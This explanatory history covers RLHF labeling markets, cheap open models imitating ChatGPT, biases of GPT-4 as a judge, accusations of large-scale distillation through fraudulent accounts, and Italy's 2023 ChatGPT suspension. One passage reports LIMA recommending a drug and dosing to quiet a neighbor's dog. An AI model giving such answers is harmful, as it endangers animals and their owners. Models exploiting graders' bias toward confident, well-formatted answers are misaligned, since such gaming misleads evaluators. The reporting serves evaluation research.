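Even Meta put off using PPO until the fourth of its five rounds of RLHF, and until then relied on a simpler method called rejection sampling. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the chat model learns to imitate the best one. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 in a similar way, except that people scored the answers.

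Rejection sampling generates answers and trains on them in separate steps, so ordinary fine-tuning software can handle the training. However, each further improvement requires many more answers. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 answers will score about 1.5 above average, and the best of 100 only about 2.5. Touvron and colleagues also found that their third version had become worse at rhyming. They had been training each version only on answers from the one before it, and solved the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

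### What was in shortest supply

A company that wants to use RLHF needs trained labelers, written guidelines, software for comparing answers, and engineers who can build reward models and run PPO. It also helps to have people who have been through the whole process before, and they were probably the scarcest of these in early 2023.

Labelers were available to any company that could pay, but careful ones were harder to find. If each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons took ten minutes, the full set would take about 236,000 hours, which 500 people working full-time could finish in 12 weeks. Touvron and colleagues saw that the finished model differed markedly depending on which vendor had supplied the data, so a company had to know how to check the data it bought.

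The best evidence that experience was valuable is how early Anthropic, a much smaller company than Google, had an assistant. Google's late release can't be used to measure its skill, because Google also had business reasons for waiting. At the March meeting, its head of AI, Jeff Dean, was asked about researchers who had left after writing a famous paper on the design of language models. He said people "with these kinds of skills are in high demand", but those researchers weren't necessarily experts in RLHF.

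According to Kahn, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022 and $89 million on staff. The first figure combines computing with labeling, so it doesn't show how much the company spent on human feedback. The smaller staff figure doesn't rule out a shortage of experts, because OpenAI may have been unable to find more people to hire.

Meta's success suggests that the shortage mattered for months rather than years. Meta described Llama 2-Chat as the result of several months of research and repeated tuning, and its methods drew heavily on published work by OpenAI and Anthropic. Universities had a longer-lasting problem, because they couldn't afford a million human comparisons even if they knew how to use them.

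### The market for labelers and experts

OpenAI was expanding its outside workforce before ChatGPT became famous. Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (January 2023) reported that the company had hired about 1,000 remote contractors over the previous six months, many in Latin America and Eastern Europe. OpenAI itself had about 375 employees. About 60% of the contractors labeled data, and the rest were programmers.

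One developer described an unpaid five-hour test for this work. He had to explain in English how he would approach each problem before writing the code. When he found a bug, he had to describe it and say how to correct it, not just fix it. OpenAI had previously trained on code from the website GitHub, which often doesn't include the author's reasoning.

Surge AI, a newer competitor of Scale AI, signed up OpenAI in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that by 2024 the company had about 50,000 contractors, only 130 full-time employees, and revenue of $1.2 billion a year, mostly from about a dozen AI laboratories. Both profiles are written for investors, and Surge was a private company, so the revenue figure is uncertain.

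Pay varied widely with skill and location. Sama's labelers in Nairobi had earned less than $2 an hour, while Surge paid between $20 and $500, according to a press report reposted by AI Compendium (2025). Well-paid work could still be insecure. A worker wrote in The Spinoff that the hourly rate dropped from $40 to $35 without warning. Colleagues who thought their jobs were safe found out they weren't only on the day they lost them.

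Google relied on contractors from firms such as Appen and Accenture. Alba reported in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (2023) that they could earn as little as $14 an hour. Some had as little as three minutes to check an answer, even on subjects as serious as the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Under the guidelines, they were to look for misleading information using what they knew or a quick web search, but did not need to do "a rigorous fact check" to judge helpfulness.

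One example in the guidelines told raters to treat the wrong year for a Michael Jackson film as a minor error. That is reasonable for one answer, but a reward model trained on many such ratings would learn that wrong dates hardly matter. Google replied that some raters were judging tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that their ratings didn't directly affect its models' output.

The raters also complained about their conditions. Google's standards for contractors' benefits applied only to people who worked at least 30 hours a week and had access to its systems or offices. In *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023), raters told NPR that they weren't allowed to work more than that. In May 2023 an Appen worker, Ed Stackhouse, wrote to Congress that the pace of work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Appen dismissed six workers in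 June, citing business conditions. They filed a complaint alleging that the company had punished them for organizing, and got their jobs back before the end of the month. Google said it was not their employer.

Similar complaints continued after Bard became Gemini. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which a rater at another contractor, GlobalLogic, said that tighter limits on her work made her question its quality. By the end of that year, a California lawyer had sued Surge, Scale and Mercor over working conditions and alleged wage theft.

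Meta invested in Scale in 2025, and Fortune (2025) described Scale's former chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as the head of Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. Palazzolo and Weinberg's *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* reported that Surge had by then overtaken Scale. Sama, which sold cheaper labor, was cutting jobs by 2026.

AI feedback has also replaced some human work. Lambert estimated that a comparison made by a model costs less than a cent, though he thought such comparisons had become practical only with models as good as GPT-4. Laboratories still pay people for tasks that models can't yet judge well. A later feature on data work, summarized by Longreads, predicts that each such job will last only until models learn to imitate it.

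### Whether ChatGPT changed every laboratory's priorities

The work laboratories had under way in 2022 suggests that ChatGPT changed their release plans more than their research, although people often credit it with turning the whole industry towards chat assistants.

| Company | Before ChatGPT | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Built LaMDA but kept it from general release | Reassigned teams, announced Bard and opened it to 180 countries and territories by May 2023 |
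| Anthropic | Trained Claude and used it for safety research | Offered Claude to outside organizations in March 2023 |
| Meta | Released BlenderBot 3 and Galactica | Released Llama 2-Chat, tuned on 1.4 million comparisons, in July 2023 |

The claim is strongest for Google. Grant and Metz saw a memo and heard a recording about the reassignments, and Google's raters began receiving AI-related tasks in January 2023, within weeks of the code red. Google also showed experimental AI features for search, email and documents at its May conference. Google had already been researching chatbots and using language models in search, so the reorganization mainly affected how quickly it turned that research into products.

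The claim is weaker for Anthropic, which had trained an assistant and was already studying RLHF. Its closed beta of Claude may also have begun before ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT probably made the company more willing to release Claude widely, since it would no longer be the first to release such an assistant.

Meta is the hardest case to judge. It had released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 before November 2022, but collecting more than a million comparisons was a much larger commitment. Touvron and colleagues named ChatGPT, Bard and Claude as products that open models couldn't yet replace, so Meta had them in mind by July 2023. The paper doesn't say when Meta decided to build a competitor, so the timing only suggests that ChatGPT prompted the decision.

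## Open models trained on ChatGPT's answers

Universities and hobbyists couldn't afford a million human comparisons, so in March 2023 they began taking a base model that was circulating online and fine-tuning it on answers from OpenAI's models instead. Researchers call this imitation training, or distillation. Within weeks, several teams had chatbots that seemed close to ChatGPT and had cost a few hundred dollars to tune, though it took longer to find out how much of ChatGPT they had copied.

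### Why the copies appeared in March 2023

Imitation training needs a good base model, and outsiders had few to choose from until February 2023, when Meta released its first Llama models, then spelled LLaMA, in sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3, which is more than ten times as large. Meta's license ruled out commercial use, but the weights (the files that contain a model's parameters) soon leaked (Rodriguez, *Meet Koala*, 2023).

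Programmers quickly got the smallest LLaMA running on cheap hardware. Willison reports in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that on Saturday 11 March someone ran a compressed version at ten seconds per token on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. By Monday another programmer had it working on a phone.

OpenAI's models had also become cheap to query, and anyone with a developer account could collect thousands of answers. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had published a method for turning such answers into training data, *Self-Instruct*, the previous December. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an example answer. They then showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, usually six of their own and two it had generated, and had it add new ones to the list. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new task. For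 tasks with a fixed set of labels, they had it choose the label first, because otherwise it tended to write inputs that all had the same label. For example, when asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct ones.

Software discarded any new task that overlapped too much with an existing one, and any that mentioned images or graphs. This left 52,445 instructions. When one of the researchers checked 200 of them, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable answer.

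Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this flawed data. On a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, almost matching the 40.8 of text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had tuned with human labor. Because GPT-3 had generated the data itself, it can't have gained much knowledge from it. It had mainly learned to answer requests, which is why the many faulty answers did little harm.

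### Alpaca

On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) applied the recipe to LLaMA in *Alpaca*. They started with the same 175 tasks but used a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Alpaca copied that model's style, though people often describe it as a copy of ChatGPT, and its answers were usually shorter than ChatGPT's.

The Alpaca team simplified the procedure and generated 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. The well-known total of under $600 excludes the cost of training that base model, the smallest LLaMA, which took about 82,000 chip-hours, compared with 24 for Alpaca's fine-tuning. At the same hourly price, training the base model would have cost up to about $340,000, so Alpaca was cheap largely because Meta had already paid for that training.

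Five of the student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model wrote which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With 179 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for Alpaca's true share of wins is about 43% to 58%. Most of the requests were also everyday ones, such as emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer is usually good enough.

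Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca fabricated information more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. The team later took down the public demo because of hosting costs and weaknesses in its content filters. Still, a reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Alpaca* quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thought people didn't realize "what a big deal" the cheap retraining was.

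### Vicuna and other copies

LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and other universities, released Vicuna on 30 March. To train it, they collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and paid OpenAI nothing for them. The conversations came from real users and often ran to several turns, so they were more varied than Alpaca's examples. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how the team removed some unsuitable conversations, split long ones to fit the model's limit of 2,048 tokens, and trained only on the chatbot's side. Tuning the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300.

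Other teams took similar approaches. The company Nomic AI trained GPT4All to imitate gpt-3.5-turbo. *GPT4All* (2023) describes how the developers filtered out large clusters of nearly identical prompts and answers, and later focused on making open models easy to run on ordinary computers. Koala, from Berkeley, was built by training LLaMA on dialogues from the web. It matched or beat ChatGPT in more than half of cases in a user study reported in *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023).

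Some developers had people write the examples instead. The software company Databricks asked its employees to write about 15,000 for Dolly 2.0, which it released for commercial use in April 2023. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), volunteers wrote and ranked the conversations for OpenAssistant, a project meant to open up research on tuning assistants. Developers can use such rankings to train a reward model, which they can't do with a collection of ChatGPT's answers alone. Human writing is slower to collect, but it isn't subject to OpenAI's restrictions and doesn't pass on ChatGPT's mistakes.

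### What "90% of ChatGPT" meant

LMSYS announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but added in a footnote that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific". It used GPT-4 both to help write the 80 questions, in eight categories such as role-play, coding and estimation, and to judge the answers. GPT-4 was given the answers in pairs and rated each out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LMSYS got the 90% figure by comparing the two models' total ratings.

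| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The 92% figure overstates how close Vicuna came to ChatGPT. By the same method, plain LLaMA has 74% of Vicuna's quality, although GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers higher than LLaMA's more than 90% of the time. A base model that often ignores the question can reach 74% only if the scale is very generous to poor answers. GPT-4 also gave Vicuna 704 points in the comparison with Alpaca but 638 in the comparison with ChatGPT, so a rating depended heavily on the other answer. In the most direct result, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher on 55% of the questions and Vicuna's as equal or better on the rest.

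Largely the same team soon studied the method more carefully. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 harder questions, each with a follow-up, and compared language models' verdicts with people's. They also opened Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors voted for the better of two anonymous chatbots. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

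"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" found several biases in language models used to grade chatbot answers. When GPT-4 compared two similar answers in both possible orders, its verdicts were consistent only 65% of the time. When they were inconsistent, it usually favored the answer shown first. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases and Claude in 24%. The test was hard, since even people could hardly tell some of the answers apart. A simple remedy is to have the model judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree.

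To test for a bias towards length, the team padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude each rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, though the team thought they had too little data to call this favoritism. If GPT-4 does favor its own style, it might also favor a model trained to write like ChatGPT, which is closely related to it.

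GPT-4 was weakest at checking mathematics. In 14 of 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer, sometimes to a problem it could solve when asked separately, because seeing the wrong answer misled it. When the team had GPT-4 solve the problem first and then showed it that solution, it made this mistake in only 3 trials.

GPT-4 agreed with expert human judges 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were shown in a different order. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable and much cheaper substitute for a human judge, but it was least reliable for close contests like the one between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

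On the harder questions, GPT-4 gave Vicuna-13B an average of 6.39 out of 10, or 80% of GPT-3.5's average of 7.94. The gap was much wider in mathematics than in the humanities. Against the other models in the study, Vicuna won 48% of its humanities contests and GPT-3.5 won 54%, while in mathematics Vicuna won 18% and GPT-3.5 won 64%.

Model judges have since become standard, but *FairJudge* (2026) still lists robustness among their open problems. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge based on GPT-4o wrote its own reference answer before choosing between two others. Its scores still ranged from about 51% to 75%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

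### The "no moat" memo

Claims like Vicuna's persuaded many people in the technology industry that the large laboratories would soon lose their lead. The best-known statement of this view was a Google researcher's memo that leaked in May 2023 under the title "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, and OpenAI didn't have one if a few students could reproduce ChatGPT for $300.

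The most thorough reply came later that month in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), from a Berkeley team that included all five people who wrote the Koala post. The team trained a series of imitation models, varying one thing at a time. They used three base models, from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 to LLaMA-13B, and between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data came from ShareGPT, with more from the HC3 collection and ChatGPT bots on Discord.

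About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers wrote that the quality surprised them at first. But adding more imitation data hardly improved the ratings, and ratings by GPT-4 followed the same pattern.

The team then ran tests with known answers: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects; HumanEval, a programming test; and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers found in Wikipedia. Training on the broad mix of conversations didn't raise accuracy on any of them, and sometimes lowered it. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the base model.

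Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. The team gave ChatGPT ten sample questions and had it generate 6,000 more, with answers, in the style of Natural Questions. They then trained separate models on this data.

| Imitation data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on the same test, so the targeted data closed almost two-thirds of the gap for the larger model. The fall from 20 to 15 with the broad data may partly reflect the scoring, which requires an exact match. A model trained on conversations may put the right answer inside a sentence and get no credit. The researchers also suspected that conversational training conflicted with the format of the tests.

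### Style without knowledge

To explain why people's ratings and benchmark scores disagreed, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the models matched ChatGPT's style. For comparison, they also had ChatGPT answer the same prompts a second time.

| Measure | LLaMA-13B | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
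| Writes a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, the copy's answers were almost as similar to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's answers were to each other. In one example, both models explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the copy's was completely wrong.

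A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject has little reason to reject either of two confident, well-organized answers. The comparison also left out programming prompts, which might have exposed the difference, because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. High agreement between GPT-4 and people is less reassuring because both can make the same mistake.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a small amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. They repeated Schulman's warning that training a model on facts it hasn't learned teaches it to guess, which makes it risky to imitate a model with much more knowledge. They advised open developers to build better base models, but acknowledged that they had used only supervised training and simple data collection, and that better methods might do more.

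Zheng and colleagues' results only partly agree. They found that training on ShareGPT conversations raised MMLU scores, and that more data raised them further.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | GPT-4's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
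| LLaMA-13B | None | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-13B | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |

The largest of these datasets is more than twice the size of the Berkeley team's, but the middle one is only slightly larger and still raised the score by almost 9 points. The different results probably have more to do with how each team trained and tested its models than with dataset size, and "no improvement on any benchmark" is too strong as a general rule. The main conclusion still holds, because Vicuna-13B closed only about a fifth of the gap between LLaMA-13B and GPT-3.5, which scored 70.0. Training on 3,000 conversations also brought Vicuna-7B's rating to its final level while barely changing its MMLU score.

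### LIMA's thousand examples

If fine-tuning mostly teaches style, a developer shouldn't need many examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning the largest LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, none of them from ChatGPT. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. The team used no reward model or reinforcement learning.

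Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants and rated LIMA's as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003. Zhou and colleagues saw these results as strong support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

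LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, so LIMA's win doesn't show that 1,000 examples are better than RLHF. In a fairer comparison, people tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca that LIMA's team built on the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with Stanford's 52,000 examples. In other experiments, filtering the examples for quality improved a smaller model's answers, while using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not.

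LIMA at first failed to follow the instructions within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 test conversations. Adding 30 conversations to its training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. This fits Schulman's recollection that about 30 examples taught the early ChatGPT to describe its limits.

Like Vicuna, LIMA relies for its main evidence on the preferences of crowd workers, whom a good style can mislead. It was also less robust than a commercial product, since an unlucky choice of tokens or a hostile prompt could produce a poor answer. Only 13 of the training examples concerned harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. It did worst when the harm was only implied. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's dog to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended a drug and gave dosing instructions. Two months later Meta, where most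 of the team worked, released Llama 2-Chat, which was trained using more than a million human comparisons, so the company evidently didn't think 1,000 examples were enough for a product.

### Inherited refusals and OpenAI's terms

Models trained on ChatGPT's answers also learned its refusals and stock phrases. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models wrote less toxic text when trained on more imitation data, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Developers therefore did not have to write their own safety examples, but their models also copied OpenAI's choices about what to refuse, including any mistaken ones. LMSYS warned that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately, since a model trained on thousands of conversations in which the assistant calls itself ChatGPT is likely to predict the same name.

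Training on OpenAI's answers also raised a legal problem. Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research because of LLaMA's license, their own lack of safety measures, and OpenAI's terms of use, which they said prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI's. Koala's developers stated a similar limit on the model's Hugging Face page. LMSYS made Vicuna's demonstration non-commercial and also cited OpenAI's terms, although it had taken Vicuna's training data from ShareGPT.

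It is less clear that those terms could bind LMSYS. A contract normally applies only to the people who accept it, in this case the users who had chatted with ChatGPT and posted the results. Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that anyone could collect a large set of ChatGPT's answers from such posts without dealing with OpenAI. They left open whether it was ethical to make progress by "stealing" (their quotation marks) a company's work.

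### Distillation after 2023

The dispute grew when the copying moved from students to large companies. According to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*, OpenAI accused the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

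In September 2026, Martindale reported that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). A laboratory can also buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct querying and resembles what LMSYS did with ShareGPT.

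If the accusations are true, they fit the Berkeley study better than its title suggests. Gudibande and colleagues had written that imitation could work with far more data or a better base model, and the accused laboratories had both. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would be 16 billion tokens, about 100 times the study's largest dataset. The methods had also changed. In its letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described a move from copying models' written reasoning to "multi-stage pipelines" that combine generated data, extensive cleaning and a form of preference training. Gudibande and colleagues had noted in their 2023 study that they hadn't tested preference training.

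Gudibande and colleagues' reassurance to companies has held up less well. They called imitation a "moderate concern" and thought a laboratory with a clear lead in capability was well placed to keep it. By early 2026, Mint reported, Chinese models rivaled American ones on certain measures after as little as a few weeks. Distillation may explain part of that, but the number of accounts and exchanges measures how much data the accused laboratories collected, not how much it improved their models. The figures also come from those laboratories' competitors, which distill their own models into cheaper versions. Computer Weekly noted that many people accuse these competitors of training on other people's work without permission.

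Anthropic also claimed that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The Berkeley team, however, found that imitation models did inherit ChatGPT's refusals. Both can be right, because a model can learn refusals only if they are in its training data. ShareGPT's users had posted all sorts of conversations, including some in which ChatGPT refused. A laboratory that wants Claude's programming skill would mostly collect answers about programming, and could delete any refusals.

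## Italy's suspension and the use of conversations for training

From ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI told users that it might use their conversations to improve its systems. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, partly because it objected to the use of personal data for training. OpenAI responded by withdrawing ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

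### What OpenAI could do with a conversation

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority later fined OpenAI, is the best record of the company's early data practices. It summarizes OpenAI's letters and defense. According to OpenAI, a pop-up had told users since launch day that the company's trainers might review their conversations to improve its systems, and asked them not to share sensitive information.

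A model doesn't learn from a conversation as it happens. The conversation affects a later model only if OpenAI selects it for training. OpenAI didn't describe in detail how it selected conversations, but a user's message could serve as a prompt at any stage of the InstructGPT training process.

OpenAI told the Garante that it first separated conversations from users' accounts, filtered out personal identifiers and had people check the result. These steps would catch a name or a phone number more reliably than details that together identify someone, such as a rare illness in a small town.

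Users could opt out of training from launch, but they had to contact OpenAI's support staff until the company added a web form in February 2023. With either method, they first had to understand that "improve our systems" included training a language model on what they typed.

### A different default for developers

Until March 2023, OpenAI could have trained on data that developers sent through its programming interface, or API, according to *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* (McKay, 2023). From 1 March, under its *API data usage policies*, OpenAI would train on API data only if the customer chose to share it. It would keep the data for at most 30 days to look for abuse, unless the law required longer.

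Altman told CNBC, in an interview reported by Search Engine Journal, "Customers clearly want us not to train on their data". The change didn't cover ChatGPT itself, so after 1 March OpenAI could still train on questions typed there, but not, by default, on those typed into other companies' apps that used the API.

### The leak of 20 March

On 20 March 2023, some users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* says they may also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The company took ChatGPT offline and later found that the same fault had exposed payment details.

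The fault was in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's servers used to fetch temporary user data over a shared pool of connections. If a server canceled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover reply was the type of data the server expected, the server accepted it and showed it to the wrong person. At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI had made a change that caused its servers to cancel many more requests.

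For nine hours, subscribers who opened their account page could see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and last four card digits, but not the full card number. Some confirmation emails also went to the wrong people. OpenAI estimated that this may have affected 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active during those hours, but believed that extremely few had their details seen by someone else.

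The affected subscribers included 440 in Italy. OpenAI reported the leak to the Irish data protection authority on 23 March because it was about to set up a subsidiary in Ireland. It assumed that the Irish authority would inform the other European authorities. The Garante learned of the leak from the press and opened an inquiry.

### The order of 30 March

The leak had nothing to do with training, but the inquiry it prompted soon did. The Garante made four further charges:

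- OpenAI hadn't properly told people that it was processing their data. This included people who had never used ChatGPT but appeared in its training text.
- It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, as Brian Hood was then complaining in Australia, although European law requires personal data to be accurate.
- OpenAI set a minimum age of 13 but did nothing to check users' ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

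The authority's president issued the order as an urgent measure, and it took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the company had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate. The block stopped it from collecting new conversations there but did not change the models it had already trained.

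### Consent and legitimate interest

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, allows a company to process personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. One is a contract, which covers data the company needs to provide the service, such as a user's message to ChatGPT. OpenAI can answer that message without training a future model on it, so the Garante told the company to choose between consent and legitimate interest as its legal basis for training.

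Consent means that the company asks first and uses only the data of people who agree. Under legitimate interest, it can use data without asking if it has a lawful purpose, it needs the data for that purpose, and people's rights don't outweigh its interest. People can object, but it is up to them to do so.

The default setting for training makes a big difference to how much data a company gets. Suppose only 3% of users ever change a privacy setting. OpenAI could then use the conversations of 97% of users if training is on by default, but only 3% if it is off.

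Consent is even less practical for text from the web, because OpenAI would have to find and ask everyone the text mentions. The company told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for its base models came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. A company that relies on legitimate interest doesn't need people's consent, but it has to give them proper notice, because they can't object to something they don't know about. The Garante thought OpenAI's failure to give this notice had made it impossible for people to exercise their rights.

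### The April conditions

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its order if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the seven due by the end of the month, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again.

| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain training to users and non-users | 30 April | New text in its privacy policy and help center |
| Show users this notice before they register or return | 30 April | Links on the home, login and registration pages, and a window for existing users |
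| Let people object to training on data from other sources, even if they don't use ChatGPT | 30 April | Web form for people in Europe |
| Correct false information about people, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Requests by form or email, with research on correction continuing |
| Base training on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
| Give users an easy way to object to training on their conversations | 30 April | Opt-out form |
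| Exclude minors by their stated age | 30 April | Refused under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Plan a real age check, to be working by 30 September | 31 May | Checks by an outside company, Yoti |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Newspaper interview and notices, published without agreement |

The age gate was weaker than the Garante's condition because it let in teenagers who said they had a parent's consent. It also relied on users to give their real age, so the Garante also wanted a proper age check. One of Yoti's methods estimated age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, which is accurate enough to stop most 8-year-olds but not most 12-year-olds.

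OpenAI couldn't fully meet the condition on false information, because a language model has no separate, editable record for each person. The company said it tried to correct errors by further training and, if that failed, kept the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI and the Garante disagreed over the information campaign. OpenAI published an interview with Mira Murati in *La Repubblica* and bought notices in two newspapers without first agreeing the content with the regulator. On 18 May the Garante expressed its "strong opposition". OpenAI later explained that it had no marketing department at the time, and offered to run a new campaign.

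### The history and training switch

OpenAI announced a simpler way to opt out on 25 April, three days before its reply to the Garante. *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* introduced a switch in the settings that turned off chat history and training together. The switch was available to users everywhere, not only in Italy. OpenAI also added a way for users to export their data and said it was working on a business subscription whose conversations it would not use for training by default.

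The switch was much easier to find than a form, but users couldn't use it to keep their old conversations for reference while also keeping them out of training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT adds training data opt-out and becomes more business-friendly* pointed out that users who opted out this way would lose an important feature.

The opt-out applied only to conversations that users started while chat history was off. OpenAI could still train on earlier ones, and it kept the new ones for 30 days in case it needed to check them for abuse. The setting did not affect the text OpenAI had collected from the web, so someone who opted out could still appear in the training data because of an old blog post.

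The switch also couldn't undo past training. Each example slightly changes many of the model's parameters, and other examples change the same parameters, so OpenAI can't simply delete one person's contribution. At a hearing in April 2024, the company told the Garante that it handled deletion requests by keeping the information out of ChatGPT's answers and out of the training data for future models, which left the existing model unchanged.

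### Whether the suspension caused the controls

The suspension caused some of the changes. OpenAI confirmed at the hearing that people who didn't use ChatGPT at first had no way to opt out of training, and that it added one after the Garante intervened. The Garante also found that the company had not committed to considering age checks until after the April order. OpenAI maintained that the law didn't require such checks and that it had introduced them voluntarily, but it had operated for four months and gained tens of millions of users without any.

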